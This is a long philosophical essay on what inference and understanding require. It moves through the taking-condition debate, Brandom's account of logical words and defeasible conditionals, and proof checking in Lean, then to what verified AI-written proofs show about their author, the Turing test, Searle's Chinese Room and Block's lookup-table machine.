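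Boghossian's most striking example uses Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that no positive whole numbers satisfy xⁿ + yⁿ = zⁿ when n is greater than 2. He supposes that the theorem follows from the Peano axioms, the usual starting point for arithmetic. Even a person who didn't mind being irrational could not infer it directly from the axioms, he says, because without a proof nobody can see that they support it. He allows an exception for people like the mathematician Ramanujan, who found many things obvious that others don't. He also imagines a creature with this step built in as a basic transition, which would go from the axioms to the theorem without any impression that one supports the other. Boghossian denies that this would be inference. A Lean user can make the proof checker work like this creature by adding one line, which declares as an axiom that the Peano axioms imply the theorem.

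In *Against the Taking Condition*, McHugh and Way (2016) reply to each of these arguments. They agree that nobody can infer Fermat's theorem directly from the Peano axioms, but nobody can directly take the axioms to support it either, and this also needs explaining. If the explanation is that there is a limit to how irrational people can be, it explains why the inference is impossible without mentioning taking. They also think someone can reason without any view on whether the premises guarantee the conclusion or only make it likely. Perhaps the word "so" just marks that the speaker is making an inference.

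They also doubt that taking helps with the depressive. Suppose he *did* believe that his fun was evidence of suffering, and this belief caused the second thought through some odd causal chain. He would still not have inferred it. A defender of the taking condition has to say what kind of causal connection inference requires, and that requirement may rule out the depressive without any appeal to taking.

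Another worry is that the condition is too demanding for children and animals, who may have no concept of one thing supporting another. Boghossian answers that children seem to understand "so" quite early, and that they probably get the idea of support when they learn to tell appearance from reality, at three or four. Quick inferences in adults are a problem too, because they don't feel as if they involve a taking. Boghossian replies that feelings are a poor guide, since someone who looks round a room accepts dozens of things about it without any feeling of accepting them.

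### Does the regress come back?

Boghossian's critics think that Carroll's regress also arises for the taking condition. Wright (2013), in *Comment on Paul Boghossian, "What is inference"*, presents the problem as a dilemma about what the thinker takes to be the case.

What she takes to be the case could be general or specific, and either way she has to make another inference. Suppose she takes it that *any* step of a certain form is good, for example any step from "if P, then Q" and "P" to "Q". She then has to notice that this step has that form and conclude that it is good, which is another inference and needs another taking. Suppose instead she takes it only that last night's rain supports the conclusion that these streets are wet. She can make an unlimited number of new inferences, so she can't have a separate taking stored for each. She must work them out from something more general,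 and then she is inferring again. Wright adds that moving all this below the level of consciousness doesn't help, because a brain can't finish an endless series of tasks either.

Boghossian at first concluded that we may have to treat following a rule as basic and impossible to explain further. He later gave two replies. The first is that the simplest takings come from intuition, a vivid impression that the conclusion must be true if the premises are, so the thinker doesn't have to infer those takings. The second is that a general state of mind can guide someone without any inference from it. For example, a tennis player who intends to play a backhand if the ball comes to his left and a forehand if it comes to his right just plays the correct stroke.

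The tennis player is a good example, but it may be more useful to Wright. When the ball comes to his left, the player moves from a general intention to a particular stroke. That move is rational even though he doesn't first have to approve it. If a mind can make rational moves like that, it is hard to see why inference couldn't be one of them. Wright had foreseen this kind of escape and drew that conclusion from it, so he would drop the taking condition altogether.

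Wright proposes instead that a thinker infers *q* from *p* when she accepts *p*, comes to accept *q*, and her only reason for accepting *q* is that she accepts *p*. Someone who comes to believe in God because she wants to go to heaven, as in Pascal's Wager, has not inferred that God exists. Wright compares inference to ordinary action. If a woman goes to the kitchen because she wants a beer and believes there is some in the fridge, that desire and belief are her reasons for going. She doesn't also have to think about whether they are good reasons, and a smart dog might act for reasons without having the concept of a reason. But Wright admits that he has no account of what it is to act for one reason and not another, so his proposal leaves much of the question about inference unanswered.

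John Broome keeps the idea that a reasoner follows a rule and tries to explain rule-following in terms of dispositions. On his account, following a rule means being disposed to do something and to have it seem right, relative to the rule, when one does it. If a conclusion seems right to a thinker in this way, she implicitly takes her premises to support it.

In *Against Boghossian, Wright, and Broome on Inference*, Hlobil thinks all three start in the wrong place. He says an account of inference needs to explain why nobody can sensibly say, "The street is wet, so it has rained, but that's a bad inference." Someone who said this would seem to contradict herself, but drawing a conclusion is an act, and it isn't obvious how an act can contradict a statement.

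Broome's "seeming right" doesn't explain it. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, arrowheads at the ends of two equal lines make them seem unequal, and a person can keep seeing them as unequal while rationally believing that they are equal. So a step could seem right to someone who rationally believed that it wasn't. Wright would have to say that it is irrational to act for a reason one thinks is bad, but this raises the same puzzle about action. Boghossian's basic rule-following has a similar difficulty, since he would have to explain why it is irrational to follow a rule one believes is incorrect.

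McHugh and Way accept the weaker principle that someone who infers *q* from *p* *commits* herself to *p*'s supporting *q*, whether or not she has any thought about support. She is irrational if she denies that *p* supports *q*, or even suspends judgement about it. They treat this as going wrong by one's own lights.

On Brandom's scorekeeping account, the woman undertakes to defend the step from the wet street to rain when she says "so", and she gives up any right to it when she calls it a bad inference. Her two commitments are incompatible, and a scorekeeper can see this without supposing that she had a separate thought about support when she drew the conclusion. Hlobil similarly remarks that someone can aptly criticize another person's inference as bad even if that person doesn't have the concept of a good inference.

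This version requires much less of a reasoner than Boghossian's account does, and it avoids the Tortoise's regress because a reasoner can be committed to indefinitely many things without thinking any of them. But Lean has no commitments of this kind. It accepts or rejects `h p`, and its users are responsible for the axioms.

### Does a reasoner have to know that she is reasoning?

Some philosophers hold that inference is self-conscious by nature. Sebastian Rödl argues in *Self-Consciousness* (2007) that someone who concludes from the wet street that it has rained knows her reason simply by believing for that reason, not by observing herself. Matthew Boyle takes a similar view of adult belief in general. He thinks that if we treat a person's reasons as causes inside her that she can only report, we overlook the fact that what she believes is up to her. Tyler Burge makes a more limited claim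 in "Our Entitlement to Self-Knowledge" (1996). He allows that animals and small children reason without thinking of reasons as reasons, but holds that *critical* reasoning, in which a person checks and corrects her own reasoning, requires her to think about her own thoughts.

Eric Marcus tries to keep self-consciousness in the account of inference while avoiding the regress. In *Inference without Regress*, he argues that someone who understands the premises and the conclusion well enough will recognise that the premises cannot be true and the conclusion false. She then sees that the conclusion must be true, and seeing this is already believing it, so she needs nothing more. If he is right, the Tortoise has failed to understand A, B and Z rather than missed a premise, because understanding them well enough includes understanding that A and B support Z. This works well for Euclid's argument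 but less well for the inference from a wet street to rain, since the street could be wet without rain however well one understands the words.

Hilary Kornblith thinks all this makes reasoning much grander than it is. Boghossian quotes his comparison of a frog with a piping plover, a small bird that nests on the ground. The frog keeps flicking its tongue at pellets of birdshot that someone rolls past, as if they were flies. When a predator comes near the plover's nest, the plover pretends to have a broken wing and leads the predator away. But if the plover learns from experience that a particular animal is harmless, it stops doing this for that animal. Kornblith counts this as reasoning, because the plover combines what it sees with what it has stored about the past, and the content of both affects what it does.

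Boghossian replies that the depressive's thoughts also affect one another because of their content, yet the depressive isn't reasoning. Kornblith could answer that the plover drops its act when it gets evidence that the act is unnecessary, while nothing in the story of the depressive suggests that evidence would change his train of thought. In *On Reflection* (2012), Kornblith also applies the Tortoise's regress to the view that we can't trust a belief until we have reflected on it. He asks why we should trust the reflection, since it is just more thinking of the same fallible kind.

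People also seem to infer things without knowing how. Susanna Siegel, in *The Rationality of Perception* (2017), describes someone in a post office queue who suddenly thinks that the clerk is kind. This person is responding to the clerk's tone of voice, face and way of handling the parcels, but couldn't say so. Siegel counts this as inference and thinks it can be reasonable or unreasonable. Smithies, in *Inference Without the Taking Condition*, likewise argues that the taking condition cannot account for all the knowledge we ordinarily think we get by inference. Boghossian would say that the person in the queue has had an intuition, and that having causes like these is not enough to make an intuition reasoning.

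Boghossian cares about this because it bears on responsibility. Mark Richard had suggested that a person may be responsible for her automatic inferences in the way that a vice-president for quality control is responsible for what comes off the assembly line, though she never touches the machines. Boghossian answers that this makes the person responsible for keeping the belief, whatever produced it, but not for the reasoning. He draws a comparison with a man who doesn't know he is colour-blind. The man's colour judgements are faulty, but it would be wrong to call him irrational.

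Much of this dispute is about which activities should be called inference. Whether a thinker needs self-awareness to respond well to reasons is a more important question, and the person in the post office is fairly good evidence that a thinker doesn't. She understands the content of "the clerk is kind" and has some practical grasp of what supports it, but she has almost no understanding of how she came to believe it.

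Daniel Dennett calls abilities of this kind "competence without comprehension". In *From Bacteria to Bach and Back* (2017), he applies the phrase to the products of natural selection and to computers. A "computer" was once a person whose job required understanding arithmetic. Alan Turing showed that a machine could do the same work without knowing what arithmetic was. Lean likewise checks proofs without understanding them. Dennett thinks comprehension comes in degrees and is built up out of competences that don't themselves comprehend anything, rather than being an extra ingredient that people have and machines lack. On that view, Lean falls short because its competence is so narrow. It can check the form of a step on any subject that someone has formalised, but it has no material inferences unless someone adds them as premises.

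### Rules and regularities

Brandom's version of the regress, in the first chapter of *Making It Explicit*, covers every kind of rule. He asks what makes it correct or incorrect to do something, such as calling a thing red or writing the next number in a series.

One answer is that a rule says so. Brandom uses "regulism" for the view that all correctness comes from stated rules, which people consult and apply. Following Ludwig Wittgenstein, he objects that people can also apply a rule incorrectly. A walker could read an arrow on a signpost as pointing toward its tail. If he needs a second rule for reading arrows, he could misread that one too and need a third, and the regress would continue like the one in Achilles's notebook. At some point people must be able to get things right without consulting a rule.

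The obvious alternative is that following a rule just means behaving regularly, a view Brandom calls "regularism". This stops the regress, since nobody needs instructions to have habits, but it only accounts for what someone does or would do, and not for what he ought to do. Wittgenstein imagines a pupil who has learnt to add 2. He writes 2, 4, 6 and so on correctly up to 1000, and then continues with 1004, 1008, 1012. When his teacher objects, the pupil says that he was going on in the same way. His numbers up to 1000 fit the rule "add 2", but they also fit "add 2 up to 1000, and 4 after that". Any stretch of behaviour fits many regularities, and if we pick one that covers everything the pupil has written, he has never made a mistake. Looking at what he is disposed to do doesn't help, because people are disposed to make mistakes too.

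Brandom answers that correctness starts in practice, in how people treat what they and others do. The teacher treats 1004 as wrong by crossing it out. In one of Brandom's imaginary communities, people beat anyone who enters a certain hut without showing a leaf from a certain tree. They treat entering without a leaf as wrong, though none of them has stated a rule about it. In the game of giving and asking for reasons, the players treat a move as wrong by challenging it.

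A critic may say that this is still regularism, but about how people punish each other instead of how they behave in general. Brandom replies that people can also punish and challenge each other *incorrectly*. For example, they might beat a man who was holding the right leaf. So he doesn't try to explain what people ought to do in terms of what they merely do, and he finds norms at every level of the explanation. Some readers will find this unsatisfying. Boghossian's first answer to the regress was to treat an individual's ability to follow a rule as basic, and Brandom does much the same with a community's ability to hold people to norms. But Brandom's starting point has the advantage that we can see people holding each other to norms.

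It also gives a sensible account of Lean. Imagine that a fault in the program made it accept a proof that 0 = 1 whenever a file exceeded a certain size. The program would do this every time, so a regularist would have to say that it was following its own rule. A regulist might appeal to the code, but the code contains the fault. It is a fault because programmers and mathematicians treat it as one. They would repair the program and retract any results that depended on the fault. Lean is subject to the norms of proof in the way that a clock is subject to the norm of telling the right time, and it would have nothing to retract because it makes no claims.

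It is harder to say whether a language model is any better placed. In *Does Content Effect in LLMs Point to Genuine Reasoning?*, Natarajan borrows three conditions for following a rule from the philosopher Diane Proudfoot: the rule-follower must be in a social setting where others treat its behaviour as right or wrong, must have been trained by example and correction, and must itself attach some weight to getting it right. Lean meets the first condition but not the second, because people programmed it. Natarajan grants that language models meet the first two but denies that they attach any weight to being right, though the main argument for this relies on an imaginary model that is trained on medieval texts and ignores Galileo.

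### What a verified proof shows about its author

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts under the heading "Sharing AI progress in mathematics". An unreleased OpenAI language model wrote them, and many come with formal proofs that Lean checks.

If Lean accepts a proof, and the program has no relevant fault, the formal statement follows from the axioms. This is a stronger guarantee than a human referee can usually give. But mathematicians still have to read the formal statement to check that its content matches the claim in the manuscript. For example, Lean defines 1 divided by 0 as 0, so a formula containing division may cover a case that the author never meant to include. A badly chosen definition can also leave a theorem with nothing to apply to. With 722 manuscripts, this reading will take people outside the company far longer than it takes Lean to check the files.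 They also have to check the reasoning in the results without Lean proofs, which OpenAI warned could contain errors, according to The Next Web.

Lean accepts any valid proof regardless of who or what wrote it, so what an accepted proof shows about its author depends on other facts. High test scores are most often misleading because the model may have copied answers from its training text, but it cannot have copied the whole proof of a new theorem. A system with a proof checker can still make thousands of attempts and keep only the ones that pass, so the number of failures also matters. A long proof offers far too many chances to go wrong for blind luck to be a serious possibility. A model that regularly finds long, new proofs must therefore be good at choosing steps, which is real inferential competence within mathematics.

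Even for people, understanding how a proof supports its conclusion takes more than checking that each step is correct. The mathematician Henri Poincaré wrote in *Science and Method* (1908) that, for most people, understanding a proof also means knowing why the steps come in one order and not another. A student can agree with every line of a proof and have no idea why it works.

We can test whether someone understands a proof by asking for more than the proof. A mathematician who understands her theorem can say where the argument would break if one of the assumptions were dropped, and why an easier method fails. If she is shown a mistake in a lemma, she can say which of her results she must withdraw. Skemp's schoolboy gave ten right answers about triangles, and what he didn't know became clear only when he was asked about exterior angles. If a model did well on many such questions, it would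 be unreasonable to also require it to accept, at each step, a separate claim that the step was valid, since the Tortoise accepted all of those claims and still didn't accept the conclusion.

None of this would show how the model found the proof. Mathematicians don't usually publish the false starts and lucky guesses that led them to a theorem, and they often present the steps in a different order than they thought of them in. A Lean proof records why the theorem holds in enough detail for a machine to check, but its author may have found it by different reasoning.

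## Speakers who infer but have no word for "if"

Robert Brandom imagines speakers who make claims and reason from one claim to another but have no logical words, such as "if" or "not". Suppose one of them looks out of her window and says, "The street is wet all over. It has rained." Her neighbour shakes his head and says, "The street-cleaning lorry has just gone past." She takes back her claim about the rain but keeps the one about the street.

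The woman has drawn a material inference, her neighbour has criticised it, and she has accepted the criticism. Brandom counts both of them as rational because they treat one claim as a reason for or against another. But suppose the neighbour had only shaken his head. If he doubted that the street was wet or that it had rained, he could express his doubt as a claim about the street or the weather. But he would have no sentence for the thought that the wet street was a poor reason to believe it had rained. A word like "so" wouldn't help, because a speaker uses it to make an inference, not to claim anything about one.

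Then someone introduces the word "if". The woman can now say, "If the street is wet all over, it has rained," and when her neighbour shakes his head at that, he can only be objecting to the connection between the wet street and the rain. He can ask her to defend it, and she can try. Conditionals, in Brandom's words, let people "say something, where before one could only do something". Brandom calls speakers who have such words logical as well as rational. He holds that logical words exist to state the inferences people already draw in practice, a view called logical expressivism.

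### Teaching the villagers "if"

In *Elaborating Abilities*, the second of his Locke lectures, Brandom (2007) argues that the villagers already have every ability that using "if" requires.

Brandom begins with what it takes to speak at all. Wittgenstein described builders who have only the words "block", "pillar", "slab" and "beam". One calls out a word and the other brings the stone. Wittgenstein asks us to think of this as a complete primitive language, but Brandom denies that it is a language. He thinks the calls are only signals, not orders, because "Shut the door!" is an order only among people who can also say that the door is shut. A language needs assertions, and assertions have to figure in inferences, so anyone who can talk must be able to make claims and sort inferences into good and bad, even if they sort them badly.

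To teach a villager "if", we connect these abilities in a new way. She learns to assert "if p, then q" in just those cases where she would accept the inference from p to q. She also learns that once she has asserted it, she must treat that inference as good, so that she is ready to assert q when she asserts p. She hasn't become any better at telling good inferences from bad ones. Brandom compares her to someone who can multiply and subtract, and who needs only to put these together in the right order to do long division. (By this standard Carroll's Tortoise never learnt "if", because it asserted the conditional and then didn't treat the inference as good.)

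"Not" works in a similar way. The villagers already treat "the patch is red" as ruling out "the patch is blue". Once they have the words "if" and "not", they can say, "If the patch is red, it is not blue."

Brandom's general claim is that speakers can build the use of logical words out of abilities they all already have, and can then use the words to make those abilities explicit. He wants this to solve a puzzle about philosophical method. Philosophers who try to explain one kind of talk in terms of another, such as talk about minds in terms of talk about physical things, always use logical words too. If those words add nothing, it is hard to see how they help, but if they add something, using them looks like cheating. Brandom answers that using them requires no new abilities but is still a new thing to do, since being able to do something is different from having done it.

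This "could" depends on Brandom's assumption that a creature can learn to connect anything it can recognise with any response it can produce. He admits that this isn't realistic. He is delighted by kittens and can recognise a disgusting smell, but he doesn't claim that anyone could train him to be delighted by disgusting smells. He sets such limits aside as psychological. So he argues only that the villagers, or a clever animal, would be recombining things they could already do if they learned "if". He doesn't predict that they would manage to learn it.

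### Does "if" make enough explicit?

Brandom also makes the more ambitious claim that logical vocabulary is "universal LX", where LX stands for "elaborated" and "explicating". A vocabulary is universal LX if speakers can build its use out of some practice that every language requires, and can use the vocabulary to specify that same practice.

Samuels and Scharp (2017), in *Analytic Pragmatism and Universal LX Vocabulary*, argue that "if" does not qualify as such vocabulary. They grant for the sake of argument that every speaker must be able to infer. But being able to infer is not enough to use "if", because a speaker must also be able to assert things, including conditionals. If the practice in question is therefore taken to be both inferring and asserting, "if" would have to make both explicit, and it does not make asserting explicit. Someone who says, "If it has rained, the washing is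 wet," asserts neither that it has rained nor that the washing is wet, and she could put the same conditional into a question or a supposition. To make asserting explicit, she would need something more like the stroke that the logician Gottlob Frege used to mark a sentence as asserted.

They also accuse Brandom of conflating describing a practice with making it explicit. His programme needs words that *describe* what speakers do, but "not" doesn't describe treating two claims as incompatible, and "if" doesn't describe inferring. Their objection about asserting doesn't apply to normative words such as "ought", because Brandom builds the use of those words out of giving and asking for reasons, and giving a reason is already a kind of asserting.

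The objection about asserting seems to hold against the definition of "universal LX". Brandom could repair the definition by requiring only that a logical word make explicit part of the practice that speakers build it from. His recipe for "if" starts from both asserting and sorting inferences, and he claims only that "if" makes the sorting explicit. The repair would make the definition somewhat less neat, but it wouldn't affect what he says about the villagers.

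### When a lorry has gone past

The recipe for "if" deals with an inference from a single premise, but people usually reason against a background of other things they accept. Brandom's later work therefore uses a more general rule, which he credits to Frank Ramsey. If Γ is any set of premises, then:

Γ supports "if A, then B" if and only if Γ and A together support B.

The villagers' street shows how the rule works:

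| Premises | Conclusion | Do the premises support it? |
|---|---|---|
| The street is wet all over. | It has rained. | Yes |
| The street is wet all over. A street-cleaning lorry has just gone past. | It has rained. | No |
| None | If the street is wet all over, it has rained. | Yes |
| A street-cleaning lorry has just gone past. | If the street is wet all over, it has rained. | No |

People answer the questions about rain using what they know about streets, and the rule converts those answers into answers about the conditional. Anything that undermines the inference undermines the conditional to the same degree, so the woman may assert the conditional only until she hears about the lorry.

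In classical logic, adding a premise never invalidates an inference, a property called monotonicity. Brandom thinks almost no reasoning outside mathematics has it. Doctors, mechanics and courts draw conclusions that one more fact could overturn. Adding a premise that no lorry had gone past wouldn't make the woman's inference safe, because she would also need premises about burst water mains, fire brigade practice and so on. The Topos Institute's *Taking nonlogical concepts seriously* (2024) makes the same point about a cat. "It's a cat" is a good reason for "It has four legs" until we learn that it lost one, and nobody can list everything that might have happened to the cat.

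Ulf Hlobil, who also criticised the taking condition, found that the conditional rule causes trouble when we combine it with two principles that look harmless. One is that premises support any claim that is among them. The other, called Cut, is that if some premises support a claim, adding that claim to them gives no support to anything new. On the villagers' street, his proof runs like this:

1. "The street is wet" supports "it has rained".
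2. "The street is wet", "it has rained" and "a lorry has gone past" together support "it has rained", since it is one of them.
3. By the conditional rule, "the street is wet" and "it has rained" support "if a lorry has gone past, it has rained".
4. By Cut, "the street is wet" supports that conditional on its own.
5. By the conditional rule again, "the street is wet" and "a lorry has gone past" support "it has rained".

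But they don't, as the table shows. The same proof works for any other premises and conclusion, so if we keep all three principles, no new fact can defeat an inference.

Hlobil and Brandom give up Cut, which treats a conclusion the same as a premise. They might be right. If the woman heard rain on the roof last night, "it has rained" is one of her premises, and the lorry gives her no reason to doubt it. But if she only inferred the rain from the wet street, the lorry takes away her reason for believing it. Brandom's own example comes from physics, where a prediction's standing changes once an experiment has confirmed it.

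Hlobil and Brandom (2025) develop this into a formal theory in *Reasons for Logic, Logic for Reasons*. As the Topos Institute explains it, we start with a list of sentences that contain no logical words and a record of which premises support which conclusions. This record comes from the subject matter, such as cats or chemistry, not from logic. We then add "if", "not", "and" and "or", with rules that determine every inference involving them and leave all the original inferences unchanged. The requirement to leave the original inferences unchanged excludes words like "tonk", invented by Arthur Prior, which lets a speaker infer "A tonk B" from A, and B from "A tonk B", so that anything follows from anything. If the record contains only trivial inferences, whose conclusions are already among their premises, the result is exactly classical logic.

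The theory also defines the content of a sentence. Each inference has a range of additions under which it still holds. The step from the wet street to rain still holds if we add "it is Tuesday", but not if we add "a lorry has just gone past". A sentence has one such range as a premise and another as a conclusion, and its content is the pair. (Negating the sentence swaps the two.) So a villager who still accepted the step to rain after hearing about the lorry would have missed part of what the claims mean.

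The rule doesn't match everything that people do with "if". By the rule, "the street is wet" supports "if the moon is cheese, the street is wet", because the conclusion of that conditional is already one of the premises. Most people would find that conditional odd. Brandom can answer that there is no single correct conditional. The textbook version of "if A, then B" rules out only the case where A is true and B is false, while C. I. Lewis's stricter version requires that case to be impossible. Brandom thinks each makes explicit a different way for an inference to be good. This is reasonable, but it leaves open which conditional the villagers would have learnt.

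### Four grades of concept use

The difference between rational and logical speakers is one step in a longer series. In *How Analytic Philosophy Has Failed Cognitive Science*, Brandom (2008) distinguishes four grades of concept use and complains that psychologists and computer scientists conflate them.

The lowest grade is labelling. If a wand lit up whenever you pointed it at something "grivey", you could discover that cats and doorknobs are grivey and that dogs and microphones are not. You might never make a mistake, but you would not know what you had found out, because nothing follows from being grivey. A parrot that says "That's red" is in the same position.

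A description differs from a label in having consequences. Suppose you have to clear out an attic full of boxes, each with a red, yellow or green sticker. At first the stickers are only labels. Then the owner tells you that red means throw it away, green means keep it and yellow means look inside and decide. Now you understand what someone says about a box by putting a red sticker on it. Speakers at this grade, including the villagers, who have no word for "if", have some understanding of the content and some practical grasp of what supports what.

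At the next grade, a speaker can put one claim inside another without asserting it. Brandom's example is "If the red light is on, then there is a biscuit in the drawer." Someone who understands this can consider a claim and what would follow from it without accepting it, so she doesn't object that the light is off or go straight to the drawer. On Brandom's reading, Frege thought that being able to entertain a claim *is* being able to accept conditionals that contain it.

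A speaker who has the word "if" can also tell the difference between what follows from a claim and what follows from someone making it. When John says that the traffic light is red, we can infer that the cars ought to stop and that John can see the light. "If the light is red, the cars ought to stop" is true, but "If the light is red, John can see it" is not, so only the inference about the cars belongs to the content of what he said. Brandom calls this ability "semantic self-consciousness". It adds to a speaker's understanding of how one claim supports another, because she can now consider and doubt the connection between them.

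The highest grade involves complex predicates. We can infer that someone admired himself from "Rousseau admired Rousseau" or "Kant admired Kant", but not from "Kant admired Rousseau". The first two sentences share no word that the third lacks, but they do share a pattern, "x admired x". To see it, we have to take a sentence apart differently from how we put it together. People need patterns of this kind to understand why "someone is loved by everyone" implies "everyone loves someone" but not the other way round. Even simple arithmetic depends on them, since it includes the principle that for every number there is another that comes next.

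Brandom argues that nothing would *count* as reaching a higher one of these grades without the lower ones. He doesn't claim that children or animals go through them in order. The proof checker Lean handles "if" and "every" without a mistake, but it doesn't describe anything, so on Brandom's ordering it has none of the concepts that those words express for us.

In 2008 Brandom doubted that neural networks could capture the full range of complex predicates, because the networks had no explicit symbols to take apart. Language models now write long proofs full of such predicates, so his doubt no longer seems a good guide to what they can do, whatever goes on inside them. It is harder to tell whether they have the lower grades, which people acquire by dealing with boxes, lorries and wet streets as well as with sentences.

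Brandom also asks whether anyone has tried to teach conditionals to other primates. An ape that goes to the drawer whenever the red light comes on may have learnt only to respond to the light. An ape that also stopped going when told that the biscuits had moved would be more impressive, but the villagers could do the same without "if". To show that it had reached the higher grade, the ape would have to accept or reject the conditional itself.

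### What a conditional leaves out

Before they learn "if", the villagers have reasons and act on them, as anyone who watches them long enough can see. They have the means to state those reasons, in Brandom's generous sense, but they haven't stated any. Until they do, they can correct an inference only when a particular case comes up, and can't discuss whether a wet street is *ever* a good reason to infer rain.

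Some competence would stay unstated even with "if", because the recipe works on inferences between sentences the speaker already has. The mechanic could then say, "If it sounds like that, the bearing is going," which is true but doesn't tell an apprentice what to listen for.

A speaker who states her reasons correctly may still not know how she reached her conclusion. Brandom points out in a footnote that someone who asserts a conditional says that one claim follows from another, not that anyone may draw the inference, let alone that she drew it herself. In *Reasoning and Representing*, a lecture handout, Brandom (2025) repeats Gilbert Harman's warning against confusing what implies what with what people do when they reason. Harman argues that a person who believes p, and believes that if p then q, shouldn't always go on to believe q. She may have better reasons against q, and should then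 give up one of her original beliefs. If the woman looks out at the back and finds the lawn and the washing dry, she should stop believing that a wet street means rain.

Suppose one villager inferred from the street that it had rained, and another heard the rain on her roof. Both could assert the same conditional. To explain how she came to believe that it had rained, each would have to talk about herself, for example by saying "I believe it because I heard it." She could be wrong about how she formed the belief, and she couldn't correct that mistake from what she knows about rain or streets.

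## A machine that talks like a person

The parrot can't give reasons when asked, and Lean doesn't hold conversations. A machine that talks like a person would do both. It could discuss any subject for as long as anyone liked, and it would give reasons, answer objections and take back claims about as well as most people do. Philosophers have argued for decades about whether such a machine could still fail to understand what it said. More recently, experimenters have asked judges to assess real programs after only a few minutes of typed conversation.

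### The imitation game

Alan Turing thought the question "Can machines think?" was too vague to be worth discussing, and in "Computing Machinery and Intelligence" (1950) he replaced it with a game. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman in another room and tries to work out which is which. The man tries to mislead the interrogator, and the woman tries to help. Turing asked how well a machine would do in the man's place. In what is now called the Turing test, the interrogator talks to a machine and a person, and both try to pass as the person. Turing predicted that in about fifty years an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of choosing correctly after five minutes.

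In a sample exchange, Turing's interrogator asks for a sonnet about the Forth Bridge, and the other party replies that it never could write poetry. The interrogator then asks for the sum of 34,957 and 70,764. The reply comes after about thirty seconds and is wrong by a hundred. So a machine may have to hide what it can do in order to pass as a person.

Turing also replied to what he called the argument from consciousness. The neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson had said in 1949 that no machine would equal a brain until it could write a sonnet because of thoughts and emotions it felt, and know that it had done so. Turing answered that by this standard, the only way to be sure that a machine thinks is to be the machine, and nobody can be sure that other people think either. Instead of arguing about that, we usually follow the "polite convention" that everyone thinks.

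He then imagined an oral examination of a machine whose sonnet begins with Shakespeare's line about a summer's day. The examiner asks whether "a spring day" would do as well, and the machine answers that it wouldn't scan. The examiner suggests "a winter's day", which would scan, and the machine answers that nobody wants to be compared to one. The examiner objects that Mr Pickwick reminds people of Christmas, and Christmas is a winter's day. The machine replies that "a winter's day" means a typical one, not a special one like Christmas.

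This is a small game of giving and asking for reasons. The machine defends its choice of words, and in its last answer it separates the conclusions the phrase supports from those it doesn't. If it kept this up on any subject, it would show a far better grasp than the parrot of what claims mean and what supports them. Turing accepted that consciousness is mysterious, but he thought we could answer his question without solving the mystery.

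### The Chinese Room

John Searle argued in "Minds, Brains, and Programs" (1980) that a machine could give perfect answers without understanding any of them. He imagines himself alone in a locked room. He knows no Chinese, but people outside pass him papers written in Chinese, and he follows an English rule book to choose which characters to pass back. The rules identify the characters only by their shapes, yet they are so good that nobody outside can tell his answers from a native speaker's.

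One sheet of paper might contain a story in Chinese about a man who gets a burnt hamburger in a restaurant and storms out without paying. When Searle then receives a question about whether the man ate the hamburger, he passes back the Chinese characters for "no" without knowing that the story mentions a hamburger. If he got the same story and question in English, he would answer "no" because he understood them.

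Searle says that in the room he does what a computer does when it runs a program. If following the rules doesn't make him understand Chinese, running the program can't make a computer understand it. On his view, then, giving the right answers isn't enough for understanding, even if the right program produces them.

According to the systems reply, Searle is only one part of a system that also includes the rule book and the papers, and the whole system understands Chinese even though he doesn't. Searle answers that he could memorise the rule book, do all the work in his head and leave the room. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't know what any of the characters meant.

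Searle's answer assumes that if anything inside the man understood Chinese, the man himself would understand it. But after memorising the rules, the man can discuss the customer's manners in Chinese, yet has no idea what the customer ordered when asked in English. He will also say, in Chinese, that he understands Chinese. Searle trusts the English answer because he tells the story from the English speaker's point of view. He finds the idea of a second point of view in the same head absurd, and it may be, but the story doesn't show that it is.

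According to the robot reply, the room lacks understanding because nothing connects its characters with hamburgers, so we should put the program in a robot with a camera and arms. Searle points out that anyone who says this has conceded that shuffling symbols is not enough. He then imagines himself inside the robot. Some of the characters he receives now come from the camera, and some that he passes out move the arms, but he doesn't know this and still sees only shapes.

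Brandom would think the robot makes a difference, at least for words like "red", which a speaker must be able to apply on sight. Searle's answer to the robot reply rests on the same assumption as his answer to the systems reply, that the robot can't know anything the man inside doesn't know. But Searle understands words even though no single cell in his brain knows where its signals come from.

The Chinese Room resembles Skemp's imaginary children, who learn music on paper and can transpose a tune but have never connected the marks with sounds. Searle would say that the children understand nothing of what the marks mean, and Brandom would say that they understand part of it. The thought experiment shows this disagreement clearly but gives people who side with Brandom little reason to change their minds.

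### Every possible reply in store

Ned Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) describes a much stupider machine, which hardly anyone would credit with understanding. A large team of programmers writes out every conversation that two parties could type in an hour, provided that one party's contributions all make sense. To keep the replies consistent, the programmers might write whatever Block's Aunt Bertha would say. The judge types a sentence, A. The machine finds all the stored conversations that begin with A, picks one at random and prints its second sentence, B. When the judge types C, the machine finds the conversations that begin with A, B and C, and prints the fourth sentence of one of them.

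The machine has a sensible reply to anything the judge could type, but Block says it has "the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a good pun, one of the programmers thought of it. He compares the machine to a man who plays brilliant chess against two grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other, a method he got from a comic book.

Block argues against the view that intelligence simply is the capacity to respond sensibly to whatever anyone says. He concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on what produces it. He rules out only some ways of producing it, such as looking up the responses, and doesn't require machines to work the way people do. He would call Martians intelligent even if their psychology turned out to be very different from ours.

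Nobody could build the machine. Suppose that a conversation draws on 10,000 words and lasts for only 100 of them, which takes less than a minute to say. Each place in the string can hold any of 10⁴ words, so the number of strings is

(10⁴)¹⁰⁰ = 10⁴⁰⁰

The observable universe contains about 10⁸⁰ atoms. If we could store one string on every atom, we would still need 10³²⁰ universes. Most of the strings are gibberish, but if only one in 10¹⁰⁰ made sense, 10³⁰⁰ would remain. Block's own estimate is for an hour's conversation of 100 sentences. He assumes there are 10¹⁵ meaningful twenty-word sentences, which gives 10¹⁵⁰⁰ strings. He also describes a smaller version that stores one reply to each thing the judge might say, arranged like the branches of a tree. Only the judge's fifty sentences then multiply the possibilities, which still gives 10⁷⁵⁰ branches.

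Block replies that the machine only has to be logically possible, because he is arguing against a claim about what intelligence *is*. If intelligence were the capacity to reply sensibly, no machine could have that capacity without being intelligent, not even one too large to build. This reply seems right. A critic could add to the definition that the machine must not work by searching an enormous list, but that is a condition on what goes on inside the machine, so adding it would concede Block's point.

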